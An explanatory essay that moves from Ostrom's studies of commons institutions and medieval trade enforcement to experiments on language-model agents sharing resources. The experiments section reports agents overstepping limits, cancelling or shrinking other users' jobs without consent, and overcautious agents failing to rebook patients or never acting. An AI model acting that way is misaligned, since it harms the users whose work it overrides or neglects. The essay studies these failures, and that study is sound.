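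In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, families own their fields privately but share the high summer pastures. The villagers founded an association in 1483 to regulate the pastures, and an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to graze animals on them. A regulation of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Since winter hay came from a family's own land, the rule tied each family's use of the commons to something its neighbours could see. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the money. Checking took almost no extra work, because the villagers already had to count the cows to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese.

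Rain is scarce around Valencia, on Spain's Mediterranean coast, and a farmer could save a season's crop by stealing water. In 1435, 84 farmers who used two local irrigation canals met to approve formal rules for sharing the water. When water is low, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer may take as much as the crops need without wasting any, but a farmer who isn't ready must wait for the next rotation. The next farmer in line is therefore usually nearby, watching for the current one to finish.

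Ditch-riders paid by the farmers also patrol the canals. They answer to a syndic, an official the farmers elect, who must farm land on the same canal. Every Thursday the syndics hold a water court outside the cathedral, in public and without lawyers. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

Books of fines survive from a similar system at Castellón, where officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser received a third of each fine. Ostrom estimates that 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 such thefts, or fewer than one for every 100 opportunities. Guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be only about 3% of the opportunities. Most fines were no more than a few pennies, far less than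 the water could be worth in a dry spell.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

The rules differed from place to place, so Ostrom looked for features that the long-lasting institutions shared. She identified seven that applied to all of them and an eighth that applied to the larger systems.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Buying land in Törbel gave outsiders no grazing rights |
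| Rules that fit local conditions | Valencia shares water by turns, while Alicante, which has a dam, auctions some of it |
| Users can help to change the rules | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Valencia's farmers elect the syndic who oversees the ditch-riders |
| Penalties start small and increase | Japanese villages went from small fines to banishment |
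| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's syndics hold a court every week |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Nepalese villagers overused their forests after the state nationalised them |
| Larger systems have several layers | Each Valencian canal runs itself, and a joint committee handles matters between canals |

Reputation matters in all the long-lasting cases. Users expected to stay and their children to inherit the land, and a reputation for honesty in one kind of dealing was valuable in others. Ostrom also describes a fisher from Port Lameron Harbour in Nova Scotia who complained by radio to a man from a neighbouring harbour who had set gear across his line. Other local fishers heard the exchange and backed the complaint. The offender apologised, knowing that they might otherwise cut his gear loose.

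Ostrom concluded that reputation and shared norms alone are not enough. If they were, she reasoned, users would not have spent so much on monitoring and punishment. This evidence is indirect, because she had no matched villages that relied only on reputation. But it is consistent with the formal models, in which a reputation record cannot deter overuse unless somebody detects the overuse.

The fines are too small to cancel out the gain from stealing. Ostrom explains them with the political scientist Margaret Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to obey a rule as long as they believe that most others obey it and that cheats are punished. A small fine reminds the offender that guards catch people and reassures everyone else, but a large one could antagonise a farmer who normally keeps the rules and broke them in one desperate week.

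In Japanese mountain villages, mounted patrols could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught on the commons out of season. If the offence was persistent or serious, the village could also confiscate the person's tools and horse and, in the worst cases, ostracise or banish the offender.

In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody cut wood illegally, and witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy. Villagers still limited how much they stole, and the commons survived. This response was much more forgiving than contagion, where one defection eventually leads everyone to defect.

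### A fishery that failed

In Mawelle, Sri Lanka, fishers used nets half a mile long to catch anchovies and similar fish from the beach. Only two nets fitted in the water at once, so the fishers shared the best times and places through an elaborate rota. They rarely disputed whose turn it was, even though violence was common in the village. The rota worked well with about 20 nets, but every new net also got a turn, which left fewer turns for the others.

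Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, one share brought its owner 1/160 of the annual catch. If two sons split an inherited share, each would receive 1/320. But if one son kept the whole share and the other joined in building a 21st net, each would receive 1/168. The family would almost double its portion of the catch at everyone else's expense.

A 1933 law limited the village to the 32 nets then in use, but officials did not enforce it. Fish prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. In the 1960s, rival local leaders used their political connections to register 24 more, and police had to stop a riot on the beach. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets but could have made good use of only 20 or 30. Fishers used each net an average of seven times that year.

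The fishers largely kept to the rota but still wasted much of the fishery's value, so a record of who took turns honestly would have shown most of them in good standing. AI agents could do the same wherever a service gives each registered agent its own allowance, because starting another agent costs far less than building a net. The Japanese villages guarded against this by giving rights to households, regardless of size, and a household needed the village's permission to split in two.

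The six cases that Ostrom classed as robust met all of her principles that applied, whereas none of the five she classed as failures met more than three. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because she derived the principles from five of the six robust cases. The sixth, a group of three groundwater basins near Los Angeles, is better evidence. The basins met only two of the principles when their users were pumping too much water. After the users negotiated water rights, went to court and set up special districts, the basins came to meet all eight principles and their condition improved, although other things may also have changed over those decades.

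Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not claim that all of them were necessary. *Coping with Tragedies of Commons*, a later review of the field, reports that other scholars, including Morrow and Hull in 1996, found the principles basically sound.

### A judge without police

Unlike farmers who share a canal for life, a medieval merchant could sell bad goods at a fair and never return. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a judge with no power to seize property could keep such merchants honest. The model is based on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that, according to the paper, European traders developed before states could enforce contracts over long distances.

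In the model, two honest traders each earn 1 from a deal, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1. If both cheat, which can also represent a refusal to trade, both earn nothing. No two traders meet twice, and nobody knows how a partner behaved before. Without a judge, cheating has no consequences, so everyone cheats. With a judge, each deal has six steps.

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
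2. The traders deal honestly or cheat.
3. A victim may complain at a cost of C, but only if they paid for a query first.
4. The judge establishes the facts and awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and later partners refuse to deal with that trader.

Let f(J) be the full cost to the cheat of paying J, including any expense of transferring the money. As before, δ measures how much future income counts. The system is stable when

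(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

Damages must cost the cheat at least the α − 1 gained by cheating. They must also cover a victim's cost of complaining, or victims will not complain. But if paying them costs the cheat more than future trade is worth, the cheat will leave instead.

Suppose cheating earns 3, a query costs 0.2, a complaint costs 1 and transferring money is free. Damages must then be at least 2 to deter cheating. If δ is 0.9, future trade is worth 7.2, so any award from 2 to 7.2 works. If δ is below about 0.71, future trade is worth less than 2, so no award works. When the system works, nobody cheats, so traders pay only for queries and each earns 0.8 a round.

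The judge relies on reputation for enforcement, because a cheat pays damages only to keep access to future partners. But the judge makes reputation much easier to use, because traders need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment. Assessing a partner's standing, by comparison, can require knowing a long chain of earlier dealings. Victims receive damages for complaining, while an eBay buyer gains nothing by warning others. Only traders who pay for queries can complain, so those who want protection for themselves also fund the record that protects everyone.

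Damages also allow offenders to return to good standing. In the ten-agent example, an agent that loses its trade for refusing to pay a fine is a net 4 a round worse off. If δ is 0.9, that adds up to 36, so the agent will pay any fine up to that amount. If one offence in four is detected, a fine of 8 is just enough to cancel the gain of 2 from overuse. An honest agent that is wrongly found guilty then loses 8, whereas under permanent exclusion it would lose 6 a round in trade, or 54 in total. However, fines cannot deter an agent that exclusion would not deter, because no agent will pay more than its access is worth.

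In the model, only the parties to a deal can complain. A court for a commons would have to hear third parties, but each of the other nine agents loses only 1 from an extra request and so has little reason to complain. A possible solution is Castellón's practice of giving the accuser a third of the fine. With a fine of 8, an agent would gain by reporting overuse if proving it cost less than about 2.7. Such rewards also encourage false accusations, so the judge must be able to tell which accusations are false.

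### Bribery and the historical fairs

A judge who keeps the records can threaten to falsify them. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report a judgment that does not exist. In their solution, traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand before every later deal. They therefore refuse and sit out the round, so the judge loses a query fee and gains nothing. Refusing is worthwhile when

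α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is what a trader could earn by paying a tiny bribe, cheating the next partner and then giving up on trade. The right side is the value of future honest trade. With the numbers above, δ must be at least 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.71 needed to keep traders honest with one another.

Stopping a guilty trader from paying the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment is harder, because the trader and the judge both gain and the trader's next partner doesn't know. Milgrom and colleagues did not solve this problem. Valencia's public hearings and elected syndics offer some protection, because farmers can watch the court and replace a dishonest syndic.

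Milgrom and colleagues used the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, as a historical example. The fairs controlled who could enter, so merchants could assume anyone they met there had no unpaid judgments. But Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* finds that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Ogilvie's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* adds that trade flourished when rulers provided these services to everyone and declined when they favoured privileged groups. Kadens's *The Medieval Law Merchant* calls the broader story of a medieval law merchant a myth.

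Milgrom and colleagues' model shows that a judge without police could keep traders honest. But the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that one ever did, because officials there could imprison a merchant caught cheating, as their paper itself reports.

### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and seemed to rely much less on officials. They sent goods to human agents overseas, who could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. Greif argued that the traders formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one member risked losing business with all of them. The evidence comes mainly from letters that survived in a synagogue near Cairo.

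Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. In their view, the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and some also belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped informally.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had always acknowledged the traders' use of courts. In his view, the question was whether courts could stop a distant agent from cheating. By his count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four legal disputes about agents, all in Jewish courts. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, he calculated that less than 1% of the content of the surviving documents concerned legal activity of any kind. Edwards and Ogilvie maintain that these documents are too unrepresentative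 to show how important the courts were. If they are right, Greif's low figures cannot show that courts were unimportant, but there is still little direct evidence of frequent lawsuits.

The two sides also disagree about Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained that a former business partner was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would trade with him. Edwards and Ogilvie believe that the accusation came before a court of law and that gossip merely supplemented legal sanctions. Greif objects that the word they read as "court" meant a hall where people gathered. The letters do suggest that traders shunned Abūn over someone else's loss.

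Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg's conclusion that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in maintaining or extending his network, so gossip could evidently spread an accusation more effectively than correct one.

Goldberg (2012) describes traders who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. Greif accepts that courts publicised misconduct, helped to define it and registered agreements. They also settled debts that documents could prove, which probably spared the traders some costly boycotts. The dispute is therefore about how much the courts did. Even on Greif's account, a close community that depended heavily on reputation also needed courts.

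### The functions that recur

Engineers are now proposing software versions of several of these institutions. The historical forms differ widely, but the same functions recur, as in the Spanish canals and the law merchant model.

| Function | Valencia and Castellón | Law merchant model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Farmers whose land has water rights | Traders with no unpaid judgments |
| Monitoring | Ditch-riders and the next farmer in line | The trader's partner in each deal |
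| Shared record | Court decisions and books of fines | The judge's list of unpaid judgments |
| Adjudication | A court of elected syndics | The judge |
| Sanction | Usually a small fine | Damages, then loss of trade for those who refuse to pay |
| Payment for the work | Farmers' payments and a share of the fines | Query fees for the judge and damages for victims who complain |

A weakness in one function can undermine the others. Mawelle had an orderly rota but could not control its membership. Abūn's fellow traders could impose a sanction but had no reliable way to lift it once he had cleared his name.

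People do some monitoring in the course of looking after their own interests, which makes it easy to overlook the need to pay for the rest. A Valencian farmer watches the canal while waiting for water, and a Törbel family wants an accurate count of cows because the count determines its share of the cheese. Where nobody has such a motive, the institution has to pay someone, and how it pays them affects how they do the work. An official who keeps part of each fine has a reason to find offenders, but also to accuse innocent people, so farmers need a way to challenge the official.

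### From villages to agent markets

Ostrom's evidence comes from fairly small groups, the largest with about 15,000 users, and each commons lay within a single country. In the long-lasting cases, populations were stable and users did not differ greatly in wealth or skills. The principals in an agent market may be unlike Ostrom's users in all these respects, and they can start new agents in seconds.

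Small penalties for first offences are especially vulnerable to false identities. Suppose that each act of overuse earns an agent 2, and that the penalty is 1 for a first offence and 10 for a second. An agent with one identity gains 1 and then has reason to stop. A principal with 100 identities can commit 100 first offences and gain 100. Leniency towards first offenders therefore requires recording offences against the principal, as a villager's reputation was attached to the household.

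A weekly court would also be too slow for software agents. An irrigator at Castellón had about 25 chances a year to steal water, whereas an agent that sends ten requests a second makes about six million a week. The operator would have to slow or block a suspect agent automatically and let a court review the decision afterwards.

Valencia's rota could carry over to AI agents more easily. If a booking site gave agents turns in a published order, the next agent in the queue could detect an overrun and would have a reason to report it. The rota would work less well for a service that thousands of agents use at once, because no particular agent would be waiting for another to finish.

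The Californian cases suggest that large groups can build such institutions if they divide up the problem. The Los Angeles pumpers devised rules for each basin in a fast-growing metropolitan area. In the nearby Mojave Desert, one agency sued to settle water rights across a region with 15 groundwater basins. Large and small pumpers disagreed about who had prior rights, and even about which basins were short of water. The lawsuit ended in 1974 without limiting anyone's pumping.

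The principals of agents that share a booking site could agree on limits for that site alone. A wider body would still have to link each agent to its principal, because a single site has no access to the principal's accounts elsewhere.

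## Experiments with AI agents in commons problems and other social dilemmas

The farmers and herders Ostrom studied needed monitors, records and courts because each could gain by taking too much. AI agents would have less need for these if training had already made them considerate, so it matters how they behave when nothing restrains them.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of AI agents in commons problems. In its fishing version, five agents shared a lake. Each month they chose how much to catch and discussed the results, and the remaining fish then doubled in number, up to the lake's capacity. Most models soon destroyed the resource, and even the best sustained it to the end in fewer than 54% of runs.

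Newer models don't restrain themselves by default either. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in one-off social dilemmas. The recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step before answering. Only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, often cooperated. Defecting earns the most points in a one-off game, so this result mainly shows that the models could identify the highest-scoring choice. Tests of agents doing ordinary work for different people are a better guide to how agents would behave in a market.

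### A shared compute budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents a shared budget of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a list of jobs overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The researchers explained their deadlines and what would happen if they missed them, but gave no numerical priorities. Agents could start, resize and cancel jobs, including other researchers' jobs.

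Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of separate agents with a single agent that received everyone's requests. They measured performance as the value of the finished jobs, expressed as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
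| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Separate agents achieved less than half as much as one agent serving everyone, even when they could talk. Conflicting loyalties are only part of the reason, because the single agent could also see every request, while separate agents had to find out what the others needed. The task was hard even for a single agent, since Sonnet 5 reached only 32% when it served everyone.

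Many agents never took any action, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also scored worse when agents started late or spent tokens on jobs that never finished. Unfinished jobs are the closest thing in this experiment to overfishing, because they use up the shared budget and produce nothing.

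Other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times a night, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Another model judged whether the owner had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Within the same scenario, teams usually scored higher on nights with such interference. Some cancellations may have freed tokens for more valuable work, but the researchers who lost jobs could still reasonably object.

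The most effective remedy for the Claude teams was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent that served everyone. The team members were evidently willing to follow a common plan, but without a lead none of them took responsibility for making one. A plan for sharing the budget is a public good, so each agent could leave the work to others.

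### Calendars, group orders and software releases

Paliskara and colleagues found similar failures with three other shared resources. In one experiment, four agents each had a software fix to test and merge before a release deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all four fixes. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams reached about 97% without a lead.

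In a fully booked clinic, agents failed through too much restraint rather than greed. Agents for urgent patients had to move routine appointments to make room and then rebook the displaced patients. When Opus 5 agents failed to get their patient seen in time, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving anyone. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Firmer instructions about booking same-day appointments and acting on information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

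In the third experiment, personal assistants shared a food order or a holiday booking. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and teams honoured it about half as often as a single agent did. The request nearly always reached the agent responsible for the final order, but in about a third to a half of cases that agent placed it before reading the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with and without a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the check and 46% of those without it.

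House rules worked less well than the check because agents could ignore the rules but not the check. Telling agents not to override one another or order too early helped the Claude teams, but they still overrode one another and performed well below the single agent. An operator that controls a shared service can often build a check like this into the software, whereas reputation takes effect only after the damage is done.

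### A recovered server that agents crowd or ignore

Groups can also waste a resource by leaving it idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so the group could finish in two rounds.

When a public report showed how many requests each server had received, all 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna chose server A first. The ten that A rejected all switched to server B, the eight that B rejected all returned to A, and the group needed four rounds to finish. Without the report, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner. Publishing how heavily agents use a service may therefore cause new congestion, even though some record of use is needed to detect overuse.

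In the main experiment, server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. In one controlled test, none of the agents tried A until their instructions explained that it might recover. With that explanation and a more detailed status report, 99% of agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 tried it immediately. The first agent to try a server that may still be down takes a risk and provides information to everyone, like the first buyer to order from an unknown seller.

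Agents crowded A once they learned it was working. In another test, nine agents had one round left and saw a record of a successful request at A. In all 24 runs that included an explanation that A would stay up, all nine Haiku agents chose A. Each time, six jobs succeeded and three failed, though B could have processed two of the failed jobs.

This waste is not a social dilemma, because switching was in each agent's own interest. With the other eight agents at A, an agent had a two in three chance of success at A and was certain to succeed at B. The agents made the same mistake because they had the same information and tended to reason in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues found unused capacity with all five models they tested. For two of the models, giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, spread requests across the servers and increased the number of completed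 jobs.

### Which failures reputation could reach

Reputation discourages conduct that benefits an agent or its principal, but several of these failures benefited nobody.

| Failure | Who gains | What a fair record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling another user's job | Possibly the agent's own user | Who cancelled it and whether the owner agreed |
| Spending the budget on minor jobs | The agent's own user | How important everyone's jobs were |
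| Doing nothing | Nobody | Whether the agent was idle or deliberately holding back |
| Ordering before reading messages | Nobody | When each message arrived and when the agent read it |
| Crowding one server | Nobody | What each agent knew when it chose |

Cancelling another user's job is the easiest case for reputation, because the system can log who did it and the victim has a specific complaint. It is more like cheating a customer than overusing a commons. But a record that counted every cancellation as an offence would discourage agents from stopping jobs that were wasting the budget.

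Using too much of a shared token budget on minor jobs is a commons problem, since it helps one user and leaves less for everyone else. A log can record how many tokens each agent used, but that isn't enough to tell whether an agent took more than it should have, because an agent with one urgent job may deserve more tokens than an agent with twenty trivial ones.

Inaction could improve an agent's reputation. An agent that never starts a job uses no shared tokens, and a clinic agent that never moves an appointment gives other patients no reason to complain. Both could have clean records while failing the people they work for. A reputation system that punished overuse but not neglect might make this kind of inaction more common.

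Records could still help with careless mistakes. A principal could use them to choose an agent that reads its messages before ordering, even if the threat of a bad rating would not make any particular agent more careful. But no single agent causes crowding, so there is none to avoid, and a queue or random numbers are a simpler remedy.

### RepuNet

Reputation has a better chance of working in games where agents gain by defecting. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents. After two agents meet, each goes through a series of steps.

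1. It writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1.
2. It updates a similar assessment of its own reputation.
3. It decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future meetings.
4. It decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom.

An agent that hears gossip rates its credibility, based partly on the gossiper's reputation. It then revises its view of the agent the gossip is about and may cut its link to that agent. The model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, without a fixed formula.

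Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator got nothing. In the second, residents of a hot region decided whether to join a programme to reduce electricity use, which would help everyone but make participants less comfortable. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could share the proceeds as promised or keep more for itself. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds of five runs.

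| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut their links to defectors.

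The prompts described ten of the agents as rational and self-interested and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. If all 20 played equally often, ten reliable altruists would have kept cooperation at 50% or more, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating when there was no reputation system. On the same assumption, the 93% cooperation rate with RepuNet in the prisoner's dilemma means that the selfish agents cooperated at least 86% of the time on average, so reputation did more than help the altruists find one another.

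Why the selfish agents cooperated is less clear. The prompts told agents to judge others and themselves on traits such as trustworthiness and "pro-sociality" (willingness to help and cooperate). Describing its own reputation in those terms might lead an agent to act generously even if no partner would punish selfishness. The tests removed self-assessments and assessments of others together, so they cannot separate this effect from the incentive to keep partners.

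The energy programme is the scenario closest to a commons, because a resident who stays out harms the whole community. But between decisions, residents only talked to one another, so the only penalty for a bad reputation seems to have been fewer conversations. That is a weak reason for a selfish agent to give up its air conditioning, which suggests the prompts account for some of the rise from 19% to 85%.

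Gossip added only two to four percentage points. In a group of 20, agents can learn a lot from their own meetings, and gossip could matter more in a larger market. About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, and the agents discussed most tended to have the best reputations. eBay's ratings were also skewed toward the positive, although Ren and colleagues describe no threat of retaliation among these agents. A system that relies on gossip to expose overuse would have to prompt agents to report it.

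### CoopEval

Reputation helped agents much less when they were told only to maximise their own points. CoopEval, whose theorem shows that reputation can support cooperation among rational players, also tested six models in four games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts gave actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so the models were not told which action was cooperative.

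In the reputation versions, agents met new partners at random each round, and there was an 80% chance of another round. Before choosing, an agent saw what its current partners had done in the last three rounds. A second version also showed what those partners' earlier partners had done before that.

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three alternatives. Under repetition, agents kept the same partners throughout. Under mediation, each agent could let a third party choose for it according to a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegated and defecting otherwise. Under contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on each agent's actions. Agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

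The scores below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last two columns show the published average payoffs for two of the games, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Reputation with deeper histories | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
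| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Reputation helped, but less than any of the alternatives. Its overall score of 0.32 depends heavily on its score of 0.67 in a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Sharing only divides the money, so the average payoff depends entirely on how often the first player invests. The 0.67 therefore shows that agents often trusted their partners, but not that those partners were honest.

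The public goods game is more relevant to a commons. Three players each had one unit, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally. A player who withheld a contribution gained 0.5. If all later partners had responded by withholding theirs, the player would have lost 0.5 in each remaining round, and there were four of these on average, so a reputation for contributing could have been valuable. Agents made only about 17% of the possible contributions, in an average that gives more weight to early rounds.

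The two Gemini models, the exceptions to widespread free riding in the first round, earned an average of only 1.01 a round, barely more than the 1 that players get when nobody contributes. GPT-4o averaged 1.13 and Qwen3-30B 1.22. Reputation in this game was apparently too weak to reward the models that started out cooperating.

The models' responses to one another's records help to explain why. They punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If agents behaved this way in a market where new identities were easy to obtain, a principal could do better by replacing its agent after every deal, even if the agent had always been honest.

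Two other results conflict with the formal models. Deeper histories reduced cooperation, although in theory they make it easier to sustain. A longer expected future also reduced it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, cooperation was 54% when the chance of another round was 0.7, 41% when it was 0.8 and 32% when it was 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the AI models handle long histories badly, but that would not explain why they cooperate less when future rounds are more likely. These tests used few repetitions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

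Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. Scores rose to between 0.99 and 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because players in that setting keep changing partners and the method needs fixed match-ups. Their finding that competition between models increases cooperation therefore does not cover reputation.

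Contracts did best partly because the experiment enforced them automatically and at no cost. In the public goods game, a player gains 0.5 by withholding a contribution, so a contract that made each free rider pay 1 to the other players would more than cancel that gain. Such a contract, like a fee for overuse, works only if someone observes each player's choice.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

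Self-interested agents can respond much more strongly to reputation when it comes with an explicit judgement. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ALIGN, a system in which agents post public messages about how others have treated them. Unlike Ren and colleagues, they told every agent to pursue its own long-term interest.

In the main game, one agent could give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c, and the same pair never met twice. The recipient then posted a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and everyone could read it before later decisions. Zhu and colleagues proved that rational agents can sustain cooperation in this game if they value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, as in CoopEval's theorem.

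| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The four models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models (o4-mini, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B and the reasoning version of DeepSeek) never helped without gossip. Even with gossip, they mostly refused to help when the last round was known in advance. Placing more weight on the future generally made them cooperate more. These models therefore behaved much as the theory predicts and as people did in Milinski's experiments.

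The results for Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B varied widely between runs. The runs were short. Each agent decided only four times whether to help, although the prompts described a game without an end, so the runs did not test whether an agent's reputation would last through hundreds of deals.

ALIGN also coped with some dishonest participants. Agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer that always refused to help others. In another test, two attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and posted false complaints about honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the messages with their own experience. This defence may be weaker in a large market, where an agent has dealt with few of the others and an attacker can create many accounts.

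The messages described what had happened and showed that others disapproved of it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a signal of 0 or 1 without saying which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when the agents knew that 1 was good, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

As in Milinski's experiments, the victim always knew who was responsible, and punishing a culprit saved money. Reputation can therefore work more easily in this game than in a commons shared by trading partners.

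### Why RepuNet and CoopEval disagree

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 93% of the time with RepuNet but 41% of the time in CoopEval's simpler reputation version. The experiments differed in many ways, and the gossip study helps separate some of those differences.

| Feature | Ren and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in a group | 20 copies of one model | A mixture of six | Copies of one model |
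| Instructions | Half altruistic, half selfish | Maximise own points | Maximise own long-term payoff |
| Record | Written assessment and score | List of past actions | Public praise or criticism |
| Response to a culprit | End the relationship | Defect | Refuse to help |
| Cooperation in the basic two-player game | 93% | 41% | 60–100% |

CoopEval's models were mostly newer, but capable models probably don't ignore reputation, since the reasoning models in the gossip study went from never helping to helping at least 69% of the time. The mixture of models may matter more. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", and a few erratic players can leave many others with records of defection that are hard to interpret. A real market would also contain a mixture of models, so CoopEval is more realistic in this respect.

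The altruistic agents probably made RepuNet's task easier. They gave others a reason to start cooperating, whereas agents in CoopEval often defected before anyone had a record. But altruists cannot be essential to cooperation, because the gossip study had none.

The ability to refuse a partner may be more important. In Wolitzky's analysis of simple records, a good mark must be worth at least the gain from cheating an honest partner (g) and at most the loss from dealing honestly with a cheat (ℓ). In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, g and ℓ are both 1, so a good mark must be worth exactly 1. Any uncertainty about its value gives agents a reason either to cheat honest partners or to deal honestly with cheats.

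RepuNet's payoffs are even less favourable. With g at 2 and ℓ at 1, a simple record should not be able to sustain cooperation among selfish agents who meet at random. But RepuNet's agents could avoid this problem by cutting their links to defectors instead of defecting to punish them. CoopEval's agents had to play with whomever they met, so they could punish a defector only by defecting, which looked the same on a simple record as cheating an honest partner.

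But partner choice alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Agents without RepuNet also formed links, and their cooperation still collapsed. Agents needed assessments of one another to choose well, and RepuNet produced those assessments with prompts that told agents to value trustworthiness and a willingness to help. CoopEval's agents received a list of actions with neutral labels and had to work out what counted as good conduct. Cooperation fell sharply when the gossip study used unexplained signals, which suggests that this difference also matters.

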